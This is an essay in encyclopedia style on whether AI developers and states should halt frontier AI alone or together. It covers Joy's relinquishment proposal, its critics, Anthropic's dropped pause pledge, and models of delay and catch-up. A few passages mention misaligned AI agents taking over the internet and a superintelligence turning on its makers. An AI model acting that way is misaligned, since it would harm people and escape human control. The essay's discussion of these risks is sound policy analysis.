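# Unilateral Relinquishment and Global Coordination in Limiting Machine Intelligence

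## What does it mean to relinquish machine intelligence, alone or together?

Relinquishment is the choice not to develop a technology, or some part of it, because those who could build it judge it too dangerous. In artificial intelligence, developers face this choice first. A company that thinks its work could cause a catastrophe can stop, keep working but offer to stop once its rivals do, or continue regardless, often arguing that it is better for a careful company to lead than a careless one.

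On 6 December 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote that the American industry should pause only as part of a global move that included China, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026). He called the chances of China joining "very low" and added "but we should try". Yet Anthropic had already slowed down by itself a week earlier, when it postponed the first and largest stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, as 杨 (2026) reported for the Chinese news site DoNews in *Anthropic CEO：除非全球一起暂停AI研发，否则我们也不停*.

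Unilateral restraint is any halt or slowdown by one company or country that does not depend on what others do. A company can therefore refuse to halt alone but still practice unilateral restraint by delaying. In a joint halt, all the parties able to build the most advanced systems stop together. People often confuse unilateral restraint with a joint halt. The blogger Scott Alexander satirizes this confusion in his dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, in which a supporter keeps proposing that America and China pause together and an opponent keeps answering that China will race ahead while America pauses.

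People who want to limit machine intelligence mostly fear losing control of it. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) surveyed the field's early thinking about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at or above the human level across a wide range of tasks. The argument is that as people hand over more decisions, they find it harder to take them back, and that a powerful enough system could do enormous harm merely by being indifferent to human survival. Another fear is misuse, including the cyberattacks and bioterrorism named in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). Whoever controls such systems might also gain overwhelming military, economic or political power.

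Many people reject the premise. The physicist David Deutsch, for example, holds that superintelligent machines will never exist, because human minds are already universal reasoners. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, describes a more current disagreement. Some people expect a technological revolution on the scale of industrialisation and worry mainly about who will share in it, while others think superintelligence powerful enough to destroy the world may be less than three years off. The value of a halt depends on who is right, but whether anyone could bring one about is a separate question.

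### Joy's proposal

The computer scientist Bill Joy, cofounder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, brought the term "relinquishment" into this debate. A 1998 conversation with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected people to merge with intelligent machines, unsettled him and led him to write *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), a long essay in the April 2000 issue of *Wired*. In it he grouped together genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics. By robotics he meant machine intelligence, particularly machines that could make improved copies of themselves, which he thought computing power might make possible by 2030.

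All three technologies could replicate themselves, unlike a bomb, which goes off once. They would also be easier to obtain than nuclear weapons. A bomb programme needed rare materials and closely guarded information, but Joy thought the new technologies would need only knowledge, which anyone can copy. He rejected defensive shields because building them would be at least as dangerous as the technologies they guarded against. He also considered escape into space, but asked what would become of everyone left behind. The remaining option was relinquishment, which meant holding back the most dangerous technologies by "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

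Joy concluded from the history of the atomic bomb that a race, once begun, is very hard to end. Fear that Hitler would build a bomb first had driven the American project, but the work continued after Germany's defeat, mainly because of momentum, in Joy's view. In 1946 the Acheson–Lilienthal report, which the project's scientific leader Robert Oppenheimer helped to write, proposed that states hand over their nuclear weapons work to an international agency. That June the United States presented a version of this proposal, the Baruch Plan, to the United Nations, which never adopted it. The Soviet Union exploded its own bomb in 1949.

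Joy's hopeful example was biological weapons, which the United States gave up developing unilaterally and without preconditions. He said the Americans had realised that such weapons take enormous effort to create but very little to copy, so their own research would end up arming rogue states and terrorists. Treaties banning biological and chemical weapons followed in 1972 and 1993.

The examples differ on whether a country can relinquish a technology alone. In the biological case, one country stopped because its own lead endangered it, whatever its rivals did. The nuclear case required rivals to agree, and they didn't. Joy hoped people could "agree, as a species" on what to give up, but the precedent he called shining was a country acting alone. He left open what a country should do if it stopped and others continued.

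He was more specific about verification, or how parties check that others are keeping an agreement. He argued that it gets harder as the forbidden activity becomes harder to tell from the legitimate one. Nuclear work had been fairly easy to verify because military and commercial uses were separable and radioactivity is measurable. The new technologies were entirely commercial. Verifying them would require inspection on an unprecedented scale, which would inevitably lead to fights over privacy and trade secrets. It would also require scientists willing to blow the whistle despite the personal consequences.

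Joy expected that nobody would need large facilities, but progress on the most capable AI systems has come to depend on chips, data centres and the electricity to run them. This helps his case for relinquishment because it gives inspectors something physical to count. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would cap the number of arithmetic operations used to train a system and enforce the cap by tracking AI chips. It concedes that better development methods could weaken the scheme and that the political will for it does not yet exist.

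### More's and Kurzweil's replies

The philosopher Max More answered Joy within weeks, in the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000). The institute promoted using technology to overcome human limits such as ageing and death. He thought Joy's plan was unworkable because six billion people would never all agree to give up technologies that promised them cures, wealth and military strength. Governments had failed to stop the spread even of nuclear weapons, which are terrifying and comparatively easy to detect. He also argued that partial relinquishment would be worse than none, because it would disarm responsible developers and leave the power with people "full of hatred, resentment, and authoritarian ambition". He concluded that open societies should speed up and work on defences. The legal scholar John McGinnis later took the same position on AI in particular.

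More also thought the plan immoral. Billions of people were suffering from diseases that these technologies might cure, and he described ageing and death as the extinction of humanity one person at a time. Even if relinquishment improved the odds of survival, he would not have considered it right. His objection comes from a different ranking of values, so no evidence about treaties or verification could resolve it.

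Kurzweil (2000), replying in October in *Promise and Peril*, conceded much more. He agreed that the dangers Joy described were real and said he often defended Joy against critics who thought the technologies impossible. They disagreed about how much to give up. Kurzweil argued that abandoning all technology was neither desirable nor feasible, and that giving up technological progress would be "economic suicide" for any individual, company or nation. He thought abandoning a whole field such as nanotechnology was hardly better, because the field was made up of many projects with different goals, all following a general trend towards smaller machines. A broad ban, he argued, would push the work underground, where the least responsible people would have a monopoly on it.

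He did accept what he called "fine-grained" relinquishment. His example was a guideline from the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, that engineers should not build anything that could replicate itself in a natural environment. Another design would make each replicator fetch its instructions from a secure central server, so that it could not copy itself without the server. He wanted regulators, technical defences and computer-assisted police surveillance in addition to these narrow prohibitions. Where a safer route existed, More also left room for this kind of narrow, voluntary restraint.

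"Disarmament" and "economic suicide" describe what happens to a party that stops while its competitors continue. They have much less force against a halt that the competitors join. Against a shared halt, the two men argued that nobody could secure universal agreement and that prohibition would drive the work into hiding. Both arguments are about enforcement, and they weaken if the work needs facilities too big to hide.

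The difficulty with fine-grained relinquishment is deciding where to draw the line. For nanotechnology, Kurzweil could ask engineers to leave out a single property, replication in the wild, but he had nothing so definite for AI. In *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil*, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2005) found that Kurzweil's next book gave detailed defences against genetic and nanotechnological threats but did not adequately treat those from AI. James Hughes, one of the writers whom Sotala and Yampolskiy surveyed, doubted that any clear boundary separates safe from dangerous AGI research.

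AI's part in building its own successors has since become a candidate for fine-grained relinquishment. Anthropic's steps of late 2026 include a 14-day wait before it uses a new model for that work. The wait matches Kurzweil's description almost exactly, though it is temporary.

### What to give up, and for how long

The most sweeping form of relinquishment ends a whole field. In 1863 the novelist Samuel Butler wanted "war to the death" against machines before they could replace their makers. The environmentalist Bill McKibben later argued for stopping AGI research. The programmer Anthony Berglas went further and proposed outlawing more powerful processors and destroying some existing ones, but then decided that this could not work. Sotala and Yampolskiy, who collected these proposals, judged relinquishment unviable because no society had ever given up a comparably general technology "for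 good". That is a serious objection to abolition, but less so to a temporary halt.

A narrower proposal is to forgo one capability and keep the rest. The usual candidate is superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Existing systems would stay in use. In *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, the supporter has to explain that a pause would slow the training of new models but let people keep using existing chatbots. Nobody can measure superintelligence directly, and most writers on it never define it exactly. A treaty therefore has to limit something measurable instead, such as the computation used in training, and depends on that measure remaining a good indicator of superintelligence.

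Relinquishment can also mean delay. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposed holding off superintelligence until 2040. The group's researchers do not think people can prevent superintelligence, only slow its arrival until the world is ready, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Amodei hopes for a much shorter delay, an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability. He argues that a delay in 2023 would have achieved little because the models of the time were too weak to exhibit the behaviour that safety researchers needed to study, whereas current models exhibit plenty of it.

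Making the halt temporary weakens More's moral objection but doesn't remove it. A year's delay postpones cures by a year, and people will die in that year who could have been saved. Amodei mentions in the same essay that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Some people also fear that a temporary halt would become permanent. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, the AI researcher Katja Grace (2026) says she thinks this is unlikely, and compares the fear to that of someone on fire who refuses to let you put out the flames in case they can never get warm again. She argues that if the technology is so valuable, people won't forget about it. Her argument, which she offers as a quick impression, is plausible for a halt of a few years, but it applies less well to one that builds up a bureaucracy and an industry with reasons to keep it going.

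Pacing, which is milder still, means developing AI more slowly than one could, without stopping. In Amodei's version, companies keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe and let outside evaluators confirm that they have. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, uses the term "capability restraint" to cover everything from pacing to abolition. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), he describes it as the ability to steer AI development and hold it back when safety requires it. He distinguishes this from progress on safety itself and from the ability to judge the size of the risk. A company might be good at both of those and still be unable to stop.

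### Who gives it up

A single researcher can relinquish only their own labour. Joy wrote that he would be morally obliged to stop his work on software if he came to believe it made the world more dangerous. In late 2026 the same idea became known as SURA, short for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness". *Contra Scott on SURA* explains it as advice that employees who think their company is recklessly building something that could end the world should quit at once and tell the press and governments why. Alexander had argued against the idea, but Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that Alexander still supports a global pause and objects only to making unilateral stopping the main or sole strategy.

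"Unilateral" also describes actions by companies, which control far more than one person's labour. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes a laboratory that halts its frontier training runs on terms it sets itself, moves the staff to safety research and products, and resumes the runs if nobody follows. An engineer's resignation has little in common with a laboratory's halt, so an argument against one may not apply to the other.

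A state can bind every company within its borders, which no company can do to its rivals. The next level is a group of companies or states acting together. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another on 12 September 2026. Endorsing a slower pace is easy, and three days later Connor Martin warned in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that the companies' competing incentives could make an actual slowdown unlikely. Amodei's plan moves through these levels in order. Anthropic admits outside evaluators on its own, companies in democratic countries then agree on common standards and limits, and finally their governments approach the authoritarian ones.

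A joint halt to frontier AI work needs agreement only from those with the compute and skill to do it, at least while that work stays expensive. That is fewer people than the six billion Max More pictured signing up to Bill Joy's plan.

What a party stands to lose by stopping also depends on its place in the race. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models restraint between a leader, which has the most capable systems, and a follower, the rival behind it. Any company or country might fill either role. A leader that stops puts its lead at risk, while a follower that stops gives up its chance of catching up and the leader can go on as before. Both are therefore tempted to continue. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes every company and country as under intense pressure "not to unilaterally slow". They asked the American government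 to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together, since those tools did not yet exist.

Whether relinquishment is a real option therefore depends on three questions. What does a company or country lose by stopping alone, and does that make anyone else safer? Can anyone get all the parties that matter to stop, and check that they have? Can they do it in time? After the first atomic explosions in 1945, diplomats failed to reach an agreement in the four years before the Soviet Union tested its own bomb. In September 2026, Amodei feared that a swarm of misaligned AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months.

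## What does a party lose by stopping alone?

Stopping causes both absolute and relative losses. The absolute losses are the benefits of better AI that a party gives up, such as medicines, economic growth and protection against other dangers, and it would lose these even if everyone stopped. The relative losses come from falling behind rivals in revenue, staff, military strength and influence over rules and safety practice, which happens only if somebody else continues. More described an absolute loss when he objected that relinquishment would leave people to die of curable diseases, while Kurzweil's "economic suicide" refers to a relative loss.

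A party that stops alone bears most of the loss itself. Suppose five laboratories are close together at the frontier. If one stops, it falls behind the other four, but the world gets new medicines on nearly the same date. If all five stop, none of them falls behind the others, and everyone waits longer for the medicines.

### Companies and states

For a company, the relative costs matter most because they can put it out of business. Anthropic had a lot to lose by mid-2026. To Vima reported in June that Anthropic's run rate, its annual revenue projected from recent sales, would reach $50 billion by the end of the month, up from $9 billion at the end of 2025. According to Quartz, Anthropic had just raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion and had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. Investors who pay that much expect growth, so a company that announced a long halt would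 probably struggle to raise more money.

A laboratory that halts frontier training would not lose its revenue immediately, since it could still sell its existing models. But as rivals released better ones, it would gradually lose customers, along with researchers who wanted to work on the best systems. These losses might also compound, because AI now helps to build AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The median respondent in a March survey of 130 research staff estimated a fourfold gain in output from using Anthropic's Mythos Preview model. The company thinks both figures overstate the true gain. Even so, a laboratory that stops improving its models also stops improving its researchers' tools, while its rivals' tools get better.

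When a company stops alone, most of the total loss falls on outsiders, such as the patients who would have taken a new drug. A state is responsible for those patients and also for its own defence. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Amodei imagines a data centre holding the equivalent of 100 million geniuses, with 10 million assigned to military strategy, 10 million to weapons research and so on. He thinks a country even three years behind could be like medieval swordsmen fighting Second World War marines. Amodei sells this technology, and his comparison is a guess about systems that don't exist yet.

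A party that stops alone gives up some defences that it would need mainly if its rivals continued, and others that it would need anyway. Anthropic says that its model Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities within weeks of its release to selected organisations. A country without such a model is exposed if its enemies have one, but much less so if nobody does. Better defences against a natural pandemic would be valuable whether or not other countries had advanced models.

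A state can halt all its laboratories at once, so none of them loses customers to a domestic competitor. The state loses ground only to other countries.

### McGinnis's argument that restraint helps the worst states

The best-known case against a country stopping alone is *Accelerating AI* (2010), by John McGinnis, a professor at Northwestern University. He began with military power. Countries have always used new technology to gain an advantage in war, and by 2010 the American armed forces depended on computing. They had ten Predator drones in use in 2001 and 180 at the end of 2007. He thought robots might do most of the fighting within 20 or 25 years. A country that gave up AI would therefore give up part of its defence, and he expected few to do so voluntarily.

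He then asked whether countries could give up AI together, and concluded that nobody could verify that they had. International institutions had already failed to verify limits on nuclear weapons in Iran and North Korea, even though a bomb requires substantial infrastructure and involves relatively few technologies. There were many possible routes to AI, some still undiscovered, and researchers with no more money than a college, or even someone in a garage, could pursue them. He doubted that a government could enforce a ban on its own residents.

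McGinnis was equally dismissive of Joy's suggestion that scientists swear an oath not to do dangerous work. He argued that many would refuse because they didn't share Joy's forecast. Governments would stop others from keeping the oath, and industry would tempt them to break it. Even a scientist determined to comply couldn't predict which discoveries would eventually advance AI.

If AI confers military power and nobody can verify a ban, restraint binds only the countries that keep their word. McGinnis concluded that regulating AI research would end up "empowering the worst nations on earth". He thought an American withdrawal would be especially harmful because he saw the United States as the main supplier of global peace, and he believed that withdrawal would give rogue states more reason to build AI. He wanted the government to fund research into "friendly" AI, meaning AI that wouldn't harm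 people, with expert panels awarding the grants as they do in medical research. He thought friendly AI could help contain more dangerous kinds if it kept a head start.

His military premise has held up well. *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026) notes reports that Anthropic had placed half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency to work on offensive cyber operations. It also describes a Commerce Department order for Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models. Governments that treat AI this way are unlikely to give it up easily.

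The garage premise is mostly wrong about the frontier, where training now takes vast numbers of specialised chips. Amodei credits American export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment with much of the country's lead over China, and those controls would have had little effect if a garage were enough. McGinnis has a better case behind the frontier, where costs fall quickly. Leahy and Alfour, in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, cite an estimate that GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, may have cost about $43,000 to train and that an equivalent now costs about $73. A small group is therefore unlikely to build the most dangerous system first, but it could eventually copy one that had once needed a data centre. Verification is also still hard at the frontier, as Anthropic considers training runs far easier to hide than missile silos.

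His conclusion needs the most revision. If Anthropic stopped, another American company would most likely benefit. If the United States stopped, the beneficiary would probably be China, where companies including Alibaba openly pursue superintelligence. Iran and North Korea would not take the lead in either case. How bad it would be for China to lead matters, but it is a separate question from whether to arm rogue states. The United States could also stop training frontier models and still keep its chip controls, which would slow China's advance. Whether that would protect the United States depends on how quickly it lost its lead.

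McGinnis called American relinquishment a grave mistake "if it were substantially possible" to build AI consistent with human flourishing. People who repeat his argument tend to leave out that condition. He thought this was possible because machines don't evolve as animals do and so needn't acquire a drive for power. Someone who thinks nobody yet knows how to control a superintelligence can accept everything he says about armies and inspectors and still want to stop.

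### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic once promised to stop regardless of what its competitors did. In September 2023, it published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, and committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger (GovAI, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, 2026). According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* (2026), the policy originally stated that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in that case.

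The company removed that commitment on 24 February 2026. The new version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), attributes the change to a collective action problem. Catastrophic risk depends on what all developers do, and if one paused while others moved ahead without strong protections, the least careful would set the pace. The developer that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

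Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons for the change. Its danger levels had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available by the time they finished. American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. And some of the safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. RAND, a policy research organisation, had said that a security standard meant to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

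Only some of this concerns losing ground to rivals. Ambiguous tests would trouble a company with no competitors. Being unable to build the safeguards is an odd reason to drop a promise to pause, since the promise was written for exactly the case where Anthropic couldn't build them in time. It becomes an argument for continuing only because of competition. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) recounts that one executive told *TIME* unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

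The new policy still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it leads and that no competitor will soon have a comparable highly capable model, it will hold back until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all its serious competitors can make such an argument, it will delay until it can too. Neither commitment covers a close race against careless rivals, the situation that worries Anthropic most. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause even when the policy did not require it.

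The old policy's record also suggests that a company's restraint can achieve something. Anthropic introduced its stronger protections against chemical and biological misuse in May 2025 and reports that the cost was reasonable. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first policy. Those steps were easier to copy, though, than halting a training run would be.

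In June 2026, Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* that a slowdown would probably be good for the world if developers could achieve one effectively, but might leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious catch up. It said that a single laboratory could pause immediately but would accomplish much less than several pausing together. A lone pause would change which laboratory led without creating the "wider deliberative process" that Anthropic thinks is missing. The company expected to join a pause if others at the frontier verifiably paused too.

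In February Anthropic warned that a lone pause could make the world less safe, but in June it made the weaker claim that such a pause would mainly do little good. A lone pause would do harm only if the new front-runner were more reckless than the old one. A laboratory that stops would also lose its ability to do safety research only gradually. It can go on studying its latest model, and falls behind only when dangerous behaviour appears in later models that it doesn't have.

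Some people distrusted the June post because of who published it. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had filed for its share sale only days earlier. The investor David Sacks, an informal adviser to President Trump, has accused the company of seeking rules that would hurt its competitors. A company about to go public has an obvious reason to conclude that pausing alone would be futile, but these suspicions don't show that the argument is wrong.

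### "Someone else will build it"

A basic difficulty with the argument that a rival would simply take over is that every laboratory can use it. According to Semafor, the heads of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind suggested in early 2026 that no single company could slow down without help from regulators. Each company is part of the competition that the other gives as its reason for continuing. Critics reply that if this reasoning justifies every laboratory in continuing, it can't be used to distinguish a careful laboratory from a careless one.

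A defender can add that their own laboratory is safer than its likely successor. That may be true of one laboratory but can't be true of all, and the people who run a laboratory are badly placed to judge. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, raises this problem with Amodei in *Full speed ahead!* (2026). He objects that Amodei describes an almost overwhelming list of dangers and still insists on pushing capabilities forward. He worries that Amodei sees himself as leading humanity down a narrow path to a glorious future, and that someone who thinks this way might launch a superintelligence without asking anyone else.

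The prediction is also partly self-fulfilling. "Someone else" needs money, methods and a reason to hurry, and the leader supplies some of each. Leahy and Alfour complain that American companies publish key techniques and let rivals train on the outputs of their best models, and that their staff sometimes leave for Chinese firms. Their concern is national security, but it also follows that a leader that stopped advancing would have fewer new methods to pass on. A visible halt might also calm a rival that was hurrying out of fear.

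The prediction could still be right. Alibaba has its own reasons to pursue superintelligence, and so does every company that expects to profit from it. If four of five competitors would continue at full speed whatever the fifth did, the fifth would be right to think that stopping wouldn't prevent the technology. But a leader's conduct affects its rivals' pace, so it is a mistake to treat that pace as completely fixed. The useful questions are how much later a dangerous system would arrive if the leader stopped, and whether anyone would use the extra time well.

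### The price of delay for everybody

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, long known for his warnings about AI, has made the fullest case that waiting is dangerous. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. About 62 million people die each year, and he thinks superintelligence might be able to prevent most of those deaths.

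He counts only the interests of people alive now and assumes they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. He supposes that if superintelligence goes well, medicine could hold everyone's risk of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. Launching immediately then gives people more expected years of life than never launching whenever (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, where x is the probability of catastrophe. This holds for any x below about 97%.

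The percentage is so high almost entirely because of the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would fall to 33%. The calculation also compares launching now with never launching, but few supporters of a pause want to wait forever.

Bostrom's next model lets people wait while safety research reduces the risk. It weighs the lives lost during the wait against the better odds afterwards. These are some of the best waiting times in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, before any adjustment for how people value the future:

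| Yearly reduction in risk | 5% risk at start | 20% risk at start | 50% risk at start | 95% risk at start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No wait | No wait | No wait | No wait |
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

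The recommended wait is longest when safety research makes slow but real progress. If it makes none, waiting only means that more people die, and if it moves very fast, most of the safety gains arrive soon. The results also depend a lot on the assumptions. If people value each future year 3% less than the one before, the recommendation for a starting risk of 50% with no safety progress changes from "launch now" to "never". For a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the same discounting lengthens the wait from eight months to 2.6 years. If life after launch is also twice as good, the recommendation is not to wait at all.

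So the paper supports racing less than readers might infer from its 97% figure. Anyone who puts the risk at 20% and expects fast safety progress should want to wait more than two years, even if they care only about people alive today.

Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have the finished system to study, perhaps for weeks or months, then somewhat more slowly for about a year. He therefore often favours moving quickly until the system exists and pausing before its full release. For a single company, this ties the absolute losses from stopping to the relative ones. It can pause at that point without falling behind only if it has a lead or its rivals pause too, so it has a reason to race beforehand. Anthropic's promise to delay while it is ahead follows the same logic.

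His model assumes that the world can choose the launch date, so the losses it attributes to delay apply in full to a joint halt. They apply to a lone halt only to the extent that it delays the technology. If rivals would build superintelligence on nearly the same schedule, few people would die because one laboratory had stopped. An opponent of stopping alone therefore can't blame the laboratory for millions of deaths and also say that its halt would change nothing.

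Other delays may also reduce the cost of a pause. Drug candidates typically spend seven or eight years in the American and European approval systems, and Amodei expects AI discoveries to overwhelm those systems unless governments reform them. A year's pause in AI would delay treatments by less than a year if regulators used the time to make those reforms.

Waiting brings another absolute loss, since dangers from existing technology continue in the meantime. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) applies this to threats such as engineered diseases, which a superintelligence might help to prevent. It argues that delay tends to reduce the total risk to humanity if AI is dangerous relative to everything else combined, and to increase it if AI is not.

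*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models the dangers of AI systems that already exist. In its simplest case, a laboratory pauses and then resumes the path it was on. The pause stops the danger that comes from each new advance but leaves people exposed to the systems already built. If safety research reduces that remaining danger at a rate m per month, a pause of d months adds as much risk as (1 − e^(−md))/m months at the original level of danger. At a rate of 10% a month, a year's pause would add about seven months' worth. If research achieves nothing, the year adds all twelve months' worth, and the existing systems are no safer afterwards. A laboratory that stops alone should therefore keep its safety researchers working, which is harder if the halt ruins it financially.

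Häggström replies that Bostrom's calculation leaves out most of what people care about. It omits future generations, whose importance Bostrom's earlier work did much to establish, and it doesn't reflect what living people would choose. Häggström thinks an ordinary person would think you were mad if you offered them a thousand-year life in exchange for even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030. He would require informed consent from a solid majority of the world's population before anyone launched a superintelligence.

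The point about future generations is strong, and Bostrom largely concedes it. He leaves an analysis that includes them for later, and cites his 2003 finding that very long delays can in theory be worthwhile if they reduce the risk of extinction. Consent is more difficult. Nobody has asked the old and the sick whether they agree to wait, and Bostrom argues that they have the most to gain from an early launch. A majority vote could go against them. But a person who doesn't want superintelligence can't opt out of its risks the way a patient can refuse surgery.

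### Against a ban on data centres in one country

Leahy and Alfour work at ControlAI, which campaigns for a worldwide ban on superintelligence, but they oppose banning new data centres in the United States alone, which they call "unilateral disarmament". Armies used AI in the war in Ukraine and in the recent conflict between the United States and Iran, and scientists and programmers rely on it heavily. Without new data centres, America would lose economic and military strength, and Leahy and Alfour see no reason why China would follow its example.

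They also doubt that the ban would prevent superintelligence. Companies could put the money into better algorithms, which would let existing data centres run more powerful systems, or build new data centres abroad, such as in the United Arab Emirates. Chinese companies would carry on as before. The country would lose a lot of ground to other countries, and someone might still build the dangerous system.

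They think it is good for a country to ban superintelligence itself even if no other country does, because a system that nobody can control threatens the government that hosts it. For the "precursors" of superintelligence, meaning the chips, current models and techniques that have many other uses, they want international agreements that take effect only once enough countries have joined.

This answers McGinnis, who assumed that whoever gave up AI would be giving up a weapon. That is largely true of the precursors to superintelligence. But a superintelligence that turned on its makers would be useless to their army, so a country that refused to build one would lose nothing worth having. How much refusing would weaken a country relative to a rival depends on whether the rival could control the system it built. If it could, the country that abstained would be at its mercy. If it couldn't, the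 system would endanger both countries, and a ban in only one of them wouldn't protect either.

A country would also have to decide where precursors end and superintelligence begins. Developers might cross that line without noticing, especially if better algorithms let them do so in existing data centres. A government that waited for clear proof would keep its military and economic position for longer, but it might act too late. Drawing the line early would make the country safer from its own laboratories, but it would give up some of the useful AI that Leahy and Alfour want to keep.

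## How long can a leader stop before a rival overtakes it?

A country six months ahead of its rival can probably stop for longer than six months before being overtaken, because some of the rival's progress comes from copying the leader, and once the leader stops, there is less and less left to copy. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, derives a formula for the time available in *Agreements Have a Clock*.

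### How the gap closes

Gan distinguishes a raw lead from a catch-up time. The raw lead is the number of months since the leader was at the follower's current level. The catch-up time is how long the follower would need to reach the leader's level if the leader stopped today. The two would be equal if the follower kept its speed after the halt, but in Gan's model the follower slows down.

The follower's own research adds a fixed amount of capability, a, each month. Diffusion, the passage of knowledge and methods from the leader, also closes a fixed share, d, of the remaining gap, G, each month. The follower therefore gains a + dG per month. While the leader keeps advancing, it keeps reopening the gap, so the follower always has plenty to copy. After the leader halts, the gap shrinks and diffusion shrinks with it, until the follower gains only from its own research.

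The catch-up time follows from some rearranging. A monthly gain of a + dG is the same as d × (G + a/d), so the quantity G + a/d decays at the constant rate d, much like a radioactive sample. At the halt it equals G₀ + a/d, where G₀ is the starting gap. When the follower draws level, G is zero and only a/d remains. The time between the two is

T = ln(1 + u)/d, where u = dG₀/a.

Here u is the ratio of diffusion to own research at the moment of the halt.

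Suppose the follower is six months behind but keeping pace, and would need T = 12 months to catch a halted leader. The follower's monthly progress is a + dG₀, where G₀ is the initial gap, a is progress from its own work, and dG₀ is progress from diffusion of the leader's advances. At that pace it would cross the gap in G₀/(a + dG₀) months, which is the raw lead of six months. T is longer because diffusion slows as the gap closes. If u = dG₀/a, the ratio of T to the raw lead is (1 + u) ln(1 + u)/u. This ratio equals 2 when u is about 3.9, so diffusion supplies about 80% of the follower's progress at the initial gap, and d is about 13% a month.

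If the gap at the halt is 100 points, the follower at first gains almost 17 points a month, of which only 3.4 come from its own research. The gap then closes more and more slowly, falling to 59 points after three months, 31 after six, 12 after nine and zero after twelve.

The 12 months is an input to this calculation, however. It comes from *How to pace the US frontier*, in which the AI Futures Project guessed in August 2026 that the United States led China by four to eight months and that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Gan worked backwards from those guesses to find the share of the follower's progress that comes from diffusion, which nobody has measured. The guesses imply a share of 58% if the lead is eight months and 94% if it is four.

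The formula is still useful for showing how much depends on that share. These are the catch-up times it gives, in months:

| Share of the follower's progress that comes from diffusion | 3-month lead | 6-month lead | 8-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 6 | 8 |
| 50% | 4 | 8 | 11 |
| 80% | 6 | 12 | 16 |
| 90% | 8 | 15 | 20 |

### Slowing down without stopping

A leader that slows down without stopping stays ahead indefinitely if its steady speed v is at least a, the speed of the follower's own research, because the gap approaches (v − a)/d. If v is lower, the follower eventually overtakes, unless the leader reaches the end of the race first.

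In the six-month example, *a* is about a fifth of the leader's former speed, so the leader could slow by almost 80% and stay in front. But slowing that much would use up most of the time it could later stop before being overtaken. At half speed, the gap would settle at about 37 points, and if the leader then stopped completely, the rival would catch up in less than seven months instead of 12.

Gan also has a fuller model in which compute keeps growing and better AI speeds up research. In this model, a leader that normally spends half its compute on making models more capable could cut that share to about 0.9% and keep its lead. The share can be this low partly because quadrupling the compute only doubles the speed of research. If the leader cuts the share to 0.5% and spends a quarter of its compute on safety, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months.

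### What a lone pause achieves in the model

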